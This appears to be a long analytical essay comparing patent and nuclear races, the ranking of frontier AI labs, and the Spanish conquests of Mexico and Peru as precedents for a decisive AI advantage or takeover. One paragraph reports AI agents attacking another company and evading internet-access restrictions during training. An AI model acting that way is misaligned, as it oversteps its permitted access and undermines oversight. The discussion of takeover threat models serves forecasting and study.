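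A leader can also spend money to keep competitors out. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery consider a monopolist that could patent a substitute for its own product before a newcomer does. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 a year, and each firm would earn 4 if they competed. If the newcomer got the patent, the monopolist would lose 6 and the newcomer would gain 4, so the monopolist will spend more to get it and keep its monopoly. This result assumes that competition reduces total profits and that whoever spends the most is certain to get the patent.

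Jennifer Reinganum dropped the second assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, spending more makes an early discovery more likely but never guarantees it, and the discovery is good enough to take over the whole market. The monopolist spends less than the newcomer because it earns profits from the old product until the discovery is made. The newcomer earns nothing until it succeeds, so it gains more from speeding up the discovery.

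A race usually has more than one prize. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) studies two firms whose efforts, along with some luck, continually change the gap between them. Several effects operate in the model, but the gap tends to move in whichever direction increases the firms' combined payoff. If the leader would gain 1 from a slightly wider gap and the laggard would lose 3, the laggard has more at stake and will work harder, so the gap will tend to close. If the leader would instead gain 3 and the laggard would lose 1, the gap will tend to widen.

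Philippe Aghion and colleagues added copying in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). In their model, a laggard must catch up before it can take the lead, and whenever a leader improves its technology, the laggard automatically gets the previous version. The gap therefore never exceeds one step, and a leader has no reason to keep innovating. Rivals that are level work hard to get ahead of each other, especially when competition between them is strong.

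If each of two level firms gets ahead at a rate of n per year, and a laggard catches up at a rate of m through its own research and h through copying, they are level for a fraction

(m + h) / (2n + m + h)

of the time. With n = 0.3, m = 0.2 and h = 0.1, this is one third. Raising h to 0.4 makes it one half.

The nuclear race fits parts of several models. The Soviet Union had far more to lose from not having a bomb than the United States had to gain from a larger stockpile. In the model of Budd and colleagues, this difference would make the laggard work harder. Stalin gave the programme top priority from 1945, while the United States built only 4 bombs in 1947. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the Americans sped up, building 264 bombs in 1950 and 644 in 1952. Truman also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The Soviet government had kept its test secret because it hoped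 to avoid such a response. But a single race is a weak test of theories that can explain either more or less effort by the leader, and American production was already rising before the Soviet test.

### A lead in time and a lead in power

A lead can be measured in time, as how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present level, or in power, as how much stronger the leader is now. The relationship between the two measures depends on how fast both sides are growing.

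Suppose two rivals, whether countries building weapons or companies building AI systems, each double their capability every four months, and one is four months behind. The leader always has twice the laggard's capability, although the difference between their levels doubles every four months. With a one-year lead, the leader would be eight times as capable. In general, a lead of L months and a doubling time of D months give a constant ratio of 2<sup>L/D</sup>.

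The ratio changes if growth speeds up or the laggard can copy. In the middle column below, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the leader's next doubling takes two months. The laggard follows the same path four months later. This is the urn model's smooth approximation with a feedback strength of 2. In the last column, both rivals double every four months by their own efforts, but copying also shortens the laggard's remaining delay by a tenth each month.

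| Months from now | Ratio with steady doubling | Ratio with accelerating growth | Ratio with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 9 | 1.61 |

With accelerating growth, the leader is still four months ahead at the end, but is nine times as capable. With copying, the lead shrinks to a little over one month after a year.

Between 1955 and 1960, the American and Soviet arsenals each grew about eightfold, at a nearly steady rate of one doubling roughly every 20 months. At that rate, a lead of six years (72 months) should give a ratio of American to Soviet weapons of 2<sup>72/20</sup>, or about 12, which matches the actual ratio in both 1955 and 1960. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead at 6 to 10 years during the build-up. The ratio had fallen before 1953 because the Soviet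 arsenal, starting from almost nothing, doubled much more often.

A new type of weapon could suddenly increase a country's lead in explosive power without putting it any more years ahead. According to the Department of Energy, the total yield of the American stockpile rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to 2,880 in 1955, as hydrogen bombs entered service. No Soviet test before November 1955 had exceeded 0.4 megatons. Even if all 200 Soviet warheads had been that powerful, they would have totaled only 80 megatons. The United States therefore had at least 36 times the explosive power, though it was just three years ahead in hydrogen bomb technology.

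Explosive power is in turn only a rough measure of what a country can achieve with it. Once the Soviet Union could destroy several American cities, attacking it became extremely dangerous, and doubling the American arsenal did little to change that. The Soviet Union still had only about 40 long-range bombers in 1956, so the danger to the United States grew more slowly than the number of Soviet warheads. As it grew, extra American warheads became less and less useful. The American stockpile peaked in the mid-1960s. In CNDP's table, the Soviet stockpile overtook it in 1978, with 25,393 warheads against 24,826, after the United States had been reducing its total for most of a decade.

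## Frontier AI development: which parts are contingent?

An AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, can help its developer do the research for the next one. If it helps enough, a small lead in AI could grow and become permanent.

Several outcomes of AI development could be contingent: which company or country leads, how capable the systems become, which technical approach prevails, and which values and institutions become fixed. Some of these may be easy to forecast even if others are not.

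### Who is ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

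Counting the models that led makes the contest look more open than it was, because companies often replaced their own model in the lead. OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini, for example, so the company led for 194 days in a row. The table reconstructs the order from August 2025 using Epoch's scores.

| Model | Company | Took the lead | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
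| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still leading in June |

Seven models led in this period, but the leading company changed only twice. Some margins were tiny. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 0.3 points lower. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and in its later table, Fable 5 trails by 0.3. Each score is uncertain by several points, so nobody can be confident which company was ahead that month.

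The ranking became less settled in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (TecAdmin, 2026, *November 2026 AI Models*).

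Different tests also give different leaders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. But Carbon came first that week on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers (IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026)). Carbon's rating there was 29 points above the tenth-placed model's, which on the usual Elo scale means users would prefer Carbon's answer about 54 per cent of the time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra first overall but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

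The leading country has been much easier to predict. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

### How quickly a lead wears off

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time such models take to match the best closed ones shows how soon a leader's capabilities become widely available. To estimate this, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model.

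The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking ability alone. It reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

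| Measure | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The lag seems to have grown slightly by the first pair of figures and shrunk by the second. Barry's later estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the lag in hacking has grown again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. There is no clear sign that the lag is growing, but the followers haven't caught up with the leaders.

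Some of the catching up may come from copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a practice known as distillation. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Opus 4.8 had been on sale for only 19 days when GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to copy it.

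### What the rankings leave out

Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so a company could be further ahead than outsiders know. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI offers its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers.

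An index of model quality also leaves out what a company can spend on its next model. Revenue pays for researchers and computing power, so a company that is slightly behind on benchmarks but earns far more may be in a better position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If computing power fed back into its own growth as in the urn model, this sevenfold lead would be hard to overcome. To draw level, China would have to be intrinsically about 22 per cent fitter than the United States at a feedback strength of 1.1, and 2.7 times as fit at 1.5. Nobody has measured the feedback strength for AI, and the American computing power is divided among rival companies, so these figures are weak evidence about which company will win.

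### Would the frontier be lower without the leader?

The capability of the best systems depends much less on which company is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best model from any other company was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored five points lower. Forty-seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro. If OpenAI had never released its model, and Anthropic's work did not depend on OpenAI's, this level of capability would have arrived about seven weeks later.

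That is a large assumption, because competition encourages each company to spend more, and ideas and staff move between them. The calculation also doesn't cover events that would slow all the companies together, such as a shortage of chips or a law against large training runs. But it does suggest that a forecast of when systems will reach a given level can be roughly right even if it is quite wrong about which company will get there first.

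### Does AI-assisted research widen leads?

Developers report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company had previously said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

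A large share of the work need not mean a large increase in speed. If AI does a fraction s of the work k times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

With s = 0.26, this can't exceed 1.35, however fast the AI is. The true gain could be higher, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if checking its results takes a long time. Lines of code are an even worse measure of the gain, because researchers also spend time choosing questions and waiting for experiments to finish.

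Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, which is compatible with the developers' figures. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement must speed up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. If each doubling of capability makes research 35 per cent faster but the next doubling takes 50 per cent more work, that doubling will take 11 per cent longer than the last. If research became 60 per cent faster instead, the next doubling would take 6 per cent less time, and progress would accelerate. Modest differences in the size of the gain could therefore lead to very different long-run outcomes.

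The evidence since then is suggestive at most. The top score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year from August 2025 to April 2026, and at about 23 points a year from then until Fable 5.2's release in November. Epoch changed its method in between, but that moved the stronger models' scores by only about a point on average, so it probably doesn't account for all of the difference. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contribution to research could speed up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

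Even a strong feedback loop widens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its rivals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have capable AI research assistants, and companies sell access to most of their models. A leader that used its best model privately for several months would gain a larger advantage.

Safety problems can also change the order. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic took a clear lead in November. The pauses may not have caused this, but two weeks is more than a quarter of the median time a model spends at the top. A forecaster who looked only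 at talent and computing power would not have predicted the pauses.

### The hardware lottery

Companies can take turns in the lead while all using much the same technical approach. Nearly all the leading language models are large neural networks, trained on chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

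Her main example is neural networks themselves. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly to show what they could do. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to suit these methods well. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did similar work with two processors and four graphics chips.

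Hooker thinks specialised hardware makes it harder to change course. Chip makers design for the methods that researchers already use, and researchers then prefer methods that run well on those chips. Each choice reinforces the other, as happened with typists and QWERTY machines, so adoption brings increasing returns. A new approach would have to justify expensive new chips before there was much evidence in its favour.

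Several companies have reached similar capabilities, so success with the current approach doesn't depend on one company's secrets. But these companies read the same papers, hire from one another, and train their models on chips that are good at the same kind of arithmetic, including the chips Google designs for itself. Their similar results don't establish that the approach is a natural one, because they can't show how well a different approach would have done with the same investment.

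The hardware lottery also has less effect than it might seem. If another approach would have reached the same capabilities ten years later, hardware affected only when and how we got them. If the other approach would have produced systems that were much easier to understand or control, the loss could be serious. Hooker gives a reason to expect lock-in but doesn't establish that a better alternative exists.

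### Values and institutions that last

A lead of a few weeks or months would matter far more if whoever was ahead at the right moment could permanently determine how society works. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events this century could have predictable effects on the very long-run future, even apart from the risk of extinction.

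MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken the sources of change that others expect to erase such effects. Rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and new technology or foreign conquest upsets arrangements that once looked permanent. But a government could use AI systems to interpret and enforce a constitution. These systems wouldn't age, and officials could compare each copy with the original to check that its values hadn't changed. If people or AI systems in power could live indefinitely, no successor would disrupt their plans.

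Such an arrangement would have even odds of lasting about 6,900 years if its chance of collapse were 1 per cent each century. To have even odds of lasting a million years, that chance would have to be below 0.007 per cent. No human institution has lasted long enough to support so low a figure, so the case for permanence rests on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet.

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical about long-run influence. He argues that the effects of most present actions probably shrink quickly with time, and that people often don't know which of their options would have lasting effects. MacAskill can accept the first point, since his argument concerns a few unusual actions. The second is harder to answer. Even someone who knows that a constitution will last may not know whether its effects will be good in circumstances nobody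 can foresee.

Others expect convergence, which would make early decisions matter less. If states and companies keep competing, those with less effective institutions may lose influence whatever their founders wanted. People with more time and better advice may also come to agree about what is valuable. But a single dominant power would face no competition, and it could prevent the free discussion that might lead to agreement. MacAskill's argument is therefore most convincing if one group gains an overwhelming lead before convergence happens.

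### How long a lead would be enough?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom argues that whether one project gets it depends on how far behind the next project is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

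Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could gain a decisive advantage even if AI capabilities grow gradually rather than in a sudden jump. The advantage depends on how much progress separates the leader from its rivals. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as today, a four-month lead amounts to more than three years of progress at today's pace. A group that kept its discoveries to itself could then have much better technology than everyone else.

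However, leads may shorten as progress speeds up, because rivals could rediscover or copy an advance sooner if they also have AI researchers. A four-month lead might become two weeks, which at ten times the speed would equal only five months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo's argument holds only if the lag in calendar time shrinks by a smaller factor than progress speeds up. Epoch's estimates show no clear fall in the lag so far, but progress did not accelerate anywhere near tenfold during the period they cover.

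Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also at Forethought, tried in 2025 to estimate how large such an acceleration might be. Their *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60 per cent that automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. If progress were evenly spread over the year, a four-month lead would equal one year of progress in the first case and more than three in the second. The estimates depend heavily on judgement, especially about how much a shortage of computing power would slow research.

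Nobody knows how many years of progress would be enough, because a model with a small general lead can consistently succeed at a particular task where another consistently fails. AISI tested OpenAI's models on a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Lee puts the two models only four points apart on Epoch's index, half the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

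Success on this network is still far from dominating a rival state. Help Net Security lists several reasons for caution, including the absence of human defenders and a router fault that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Other abilities also spread quickly. In a November test by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of its hacking objectives and a freely available DeepSeek model 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was larger in the harder of the two scenarios, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

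Rivals would also have time to react if they saw a decisive lead coming. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give another country control, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. Fear of such sabotage could deter everyone from trying. This deterrence works only if states can tell how far ahead a project is. A leader that keeps its best models private and does most of its research with them would be hard to assess from outside, and its rivals might attack too late or attack a project that posed no such threat.

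## The conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires: accident or capability?

Between 1519 and 1533, small Spanish expeditions brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Incas with 168. Both men were extraordinarily lucky, but two such results within fifteen years are hard to explain by luck alone. Small changes in earlier events might have prevented Cortés's own success, even if some Spanish expedition was likely to conquer Mexico eventually.

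### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Mexica, the people of the island city of Tenochtitlan, dominated the Aztec empire and its several million inhabitants. Most of the figures below come from Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) and Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which relies on Wikipedia. The figures for the native armies are very rough estimates.

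| Date | Event | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1519 | Cortés lands in Mexico without the permission of the governor of Cuba | About 500 Spaniards and 13 to 15 horses |
| September 1519 | The Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Mexica, fight the Spanish and then join them | Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalan warriors |
| November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan, where the emperor Moctezuma receives him | The city has 200,000 to 250,000 people |
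| Spring 1520 | Pánfilo de Narváez lands to arrest Cortés, who defeats him and takes over his army | Narváez has about twice as many men as Cortés |
| 30 June 1520 | The Spanish flee from Tenochtitlan | 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans die |
| Late 1520 | Smallpox spreads through central Mexico | |
| May 1521 | The siege of Tenochtitlan begins | About 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies face 80,000 to 300,000 defenders |
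| August 1521 | The city falls | |

The flight from Tenochtitlan nearly ended the campaign. While Cortés was on the coast dealing with Narváez, who had been sent with an army to arrest him, the men he had left in the city massacred Mexica at a religious festival, and the population rose against them. Cortés returned before the Spaniards fled, and on the night of the flight he lost about as many of them as he had first landed with. He would have had almost nobody left if Narváez's men had not joined him.

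Tlaxcala took in the survivors when it could have killed them. Cortés also nearly died during the siege. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* describes a Tlaxcalan picture of native warriors helping him to safety after he was wounded. Cortés left this episode out of his own account.

His account of Moctezuma's arrest is also unreliable, and this matters more. Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma a week after arriving and then ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Townsend, drawing on the work of Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest probably happened only in April 1520, when Narváez's arrival left Cortés with nothing to lose. While he was supposedly in control, Cortés sent no news of his triumph to anyone, although his men could build ships to carry it. One of his captains recalled that nobody could go more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission.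 Cortés also had a legal motive to exaggerate. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped to claim that Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled.

### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec empire. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts its population at 8 to 10 million, of whom only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* describes the empire as a fragile collection of conquered states that obeyed because of Inca military power.

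Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war. Sheppard recounts in *The Inca Civil War* that the emperor Huayna Capac died while campaigning in Ecuador with his son Atahualpa. An elder son, Huascar, took the throne in the capital, Cuzco. The brothers fought, and Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro approached in 1532. By then Pizarro's force had grown to 260 men, 62 of them on horseback, though some stayed on the coast.

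On 16 November, Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro in the square of Cajamarca. The 168 Spaniards ambushed him, massacred his guards and took him prisoner, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*. Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art at Southern Methodist University, thinks the Incas were overconfident. If Atahualpa had stayed with his army, Pizarro would have had to fight it in the open or retreat to the coast.

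After Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon, the Spanish used their prisoner to give orders to the empire. In 1533 they killed him, took Cuzco with the help of some of the Inca generals, and installed another prince, Manco, as a puppet emperor. Manco rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but they could not retake Cuzco. World History Encyclopedia counts 36 years of guerrilla war before the last Inca resistance ended in 1572, so it took the Spanish four decades to control the empire.

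### Was it a small force?

Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were of broadly similar size. The number of Spaniards who landed in 1519 also understates how many took part in the conquest. Cortés lost at least 400 men in the flight from the city and still had 1,000 at the siege, so he needed at least 1,400 in all, and nearly two thirds of them must have arrived after the first landing.

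The historian Matthew Restall therefore treats the story of a few hundred victorious Spaniards as a myth. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many ways a civil war between native peoples. The allies also kept fighting after 1521. In 1560, the rulers of Huejotzingo reminded the king that their people had served in campaigns from Michoacán to Guatemala, according to an extract from the book in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012).

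These allies had their own aims. Carballo (2021) explains in *Native conquistadors* that the Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztec empire for decades before they met Cortés. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually collected tribute from the cities it defeated but left their government and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect that Spain would try to rule them directly.

Having allies explains how 1,000 Spaniards could besiege a city of more than 200,000 people, but not why the Spanish ended up ruling those allies, or why Tlaxcala, which had never managed to defeat the Mexica, could do so once the Spanish came.

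In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo suggested that conquest is partly a diplomatic process. A newcomer doesn't need to be stronger than everyone at once, because each victory attracts allies who help win the next battle. This positive feedback can turn a small early success into a large army.

But the same feedback should have worked against Cortés after he fled Tenochtitlan, when he looked beaten. Some of his allies did desert him. He survived because a few people, the rulers of Tlaxcala, made the crucial decision to keep supporting him. His personal success therefore looks contingent, unless they had strong reasons to stay with the Spanish whatever happened.

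### Steel, horses and ships

Townsend thinks the Tlaxcalans had strong reasons to make peace with the Spanish, and that the main one was technology. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before their rulers made peace. He kept watch day and night with long-range weapons so that the Tlaxcalans could not attack his camp in the same way. They had learned that they could not protect their families from the Spanish, and they did not want another powerful enemy besides the Mexica. They also understood that ships could bring more Spaniards.

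The Spanish were very hard to beat on open ground. Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour, while Spanish crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour. Groups of about 200 Spaniards could hold off much larger forces, and three horsemen could turn a desperate fight into a rout of their opponents. In the campaign that followed the flight, Cortés recorded the first death among his men only after several weeks and many battles. He had reasons to understate his losses, but he would have found it hard to hide large ones from the other survivors.

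The Spanish advantage was much smaller in confined places. On at least two occasions, native forces ambushed and killed more than 40 Spaniards in narrow gorges, and the causeways of Tenochtitlan were as dangerous. Small sailing warships built on the spot by Cortés's shipbuilder later gave the Spanish control of the lake around the city.

When a questioner at his talk mentioned an article that described Spanish armour as impervious to Aztec weapons, Kokotajlo replied that the article exaggerated the armour's advantage. Many Spaniards exchanged it for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reports that R. Alan Covey's history of the Inca conquest describes Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. A people with several decades to adapt might have closed much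 of the technological gap.

The biologist Jared Diamond, whose argument Townsend adopts, traces the military imbalance to the wild plants of each region. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had protein-rich wheat and peas, which made early farming worthwhile. The ancestor of maize was nearly useless as food and took thousands of years of breeding to improve. Full-time farming, dense populations and the technologies that depended on them therefore came later in the Americas. If Diamond is right, the imbalance existed long before Cortés was born, and no decision by Moctezuma could have removed it quickly.

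### Smallpox

Disease also gave Europeans an advantage, but its timing differed in the two conquests. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and fled, so it cannot explain those events. It may have made the later siege of the capital much easier by killing many of the defenders, including Moctezuma's successor. But it killed Tlaxcalans too, so Townsend doubts that it decided the war.

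An epidemic reached Peru before Pizarro did. According to Diamond, smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements and killed Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his chosen heir, which led to the war between Huascar and Atahualpa. If so, the civil war that seems to be Pizarro's greatest stroke of luck was partly caused by earlier Spanish contact.

Chance determined the date of each smallpox outbreak, but almost any series of European expeditions would have brought the disease to people who had no immunity, so smallpox should not be classed as an accident. An observer who knew this in 1500 would have had another reason to expect European conquests, even though the role of smallpox makes the Spaniards look less skilful.

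### Experience and captured rulers

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country better. He concludes that the Spanish also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés, whom he spoke to before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

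Seizing rulers is the clearest example of a method the Spanish reused, but it had mixed results. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him in captivity, which gave Pizarro time to bring in reinforcements. Moctezuma's arrest did not prevent the uprising that drove Cortés out.

Manco's rebellion is a better test of how much the Spanish depended on surprise. By 1536 the Incas had more than three years' experience of horses, steel and Spanish treachery. They fought more effectively, as the four lost Spanish columns show, but still failed to retake their capital. By then the Spanish also had more men and many Andean allies. The Incas' inexperience probably explains why their empire fell so fast, but the rebellion's failure suggests that knowing the Spanish better would not have been enough to save it.

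### Comparing other expeditions

Pizarro copied Cortés, so their similar results in Mexico and Peru are weaker evidence of capability than two independent successes would be. The Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean avoid part of this problem. In 1506 the commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of the ocean's main ports, and by 1513 he had taken several of them. Kokotajlo reports that Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, that his opponents sometimes had more cannon, and that neither plague nor civil war helped him. Like the Spanish, he relied on local allies.

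Albuquerque's campaigns are good evidence that small European forces could win far from home without smallpox, but they are less useful for judging what would have happened in Mexico. Albuquerque wanted ports rather than an empire, so he did not have to hold the interior of India. His fleet could attack one port at a time and leave if the attack went badly, as it did at Aden in 1513.

Kokotajlo predicted that there would be a third case like those of Cortés and Pizarro, searched for one and found Albuquerque. The successful prediction is some evidence, but a search for conquerors doesn't turn up the people who failed. When someone asked him about failed expeditions, he guessed that between six and a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that Pizarro and Cortés nearly did the same.

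Steel and horses were not enough for the Spanish to conquer Florida or southern Chile. After losing to Cortés, Narváez led an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the several hundred men who marched inland reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century.

The Aztec and Inca empires each had an emperor to capture, a tribute system to take over, and many subjects who resented their rulers. Despite the empires' size, these features made them easier for a small force to conquer than Florida and southern Chile, which had no emperor or imperial tribute system.

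Many Spanish expeditions failed, which matters when estimating the chances of a particular expedition. The failures matter less to the question of whether a large American empire could survive contact with Spain, because the relevant cases are the Aztec and Inca empires, and both fell.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Townsend argues that the Spanish were in desperate trouble more than once, but also that conquest by Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" was inevitable. Both claims can be true if expeditions kept coming. Juan de Grijalva reached the Mexican coast in 1518, Cortés in 1519, and Narváez, with a larger army than Cortés's, in 1520.

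If each expedition has a chance p of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of n expeditions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each expedition has a 20 per cent chance of success, any one of them will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent with five expeditions and 89 per cent with ten. A forecaster could therefore expect Cortés to lose and still be fairly confident that the Aztec empire would fall.

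The calculation is less reassuring if nobody knows p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 30 per cent, because Spanish advantages are decisive, or 1 per cent, because they aren't. The first expedition then has a 15.5 per cent chance of success. If each of ten expeditions independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success would be 81 per cent. Here it is only 53 per cent, because there is an even chance that Spanish advantages aren't decisive, which would make every expedition likely to fail.

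The chance of conquest could also change from one attempt to the next. Defenders who beat the first expedition would have captured weapons and horses, and would be less likely to invite the next commander into their capital. But the Spanish would have learned who the empire's enemies were, and even a failed expedition could leave smallpox behind.

Pedro de Alvarado's expedition to Ecuador suggests that when one commander failed, another Spaniard could take the territory instead. Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. As Dyck recounts from W. George Lovell's history, many of his party died crossing the snow-covered Andes, and he then found that a rival Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already founded a city there.

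Townsend's word "inevitable" is still too strong. A Mexica victory in 1520 might have delayed the conquest for decades, and a later settlement could have left native states with much more power. The evidence supports predicting that Spain would probably come to dominate central Mexico, but not when, under which conqueror or on what terms.

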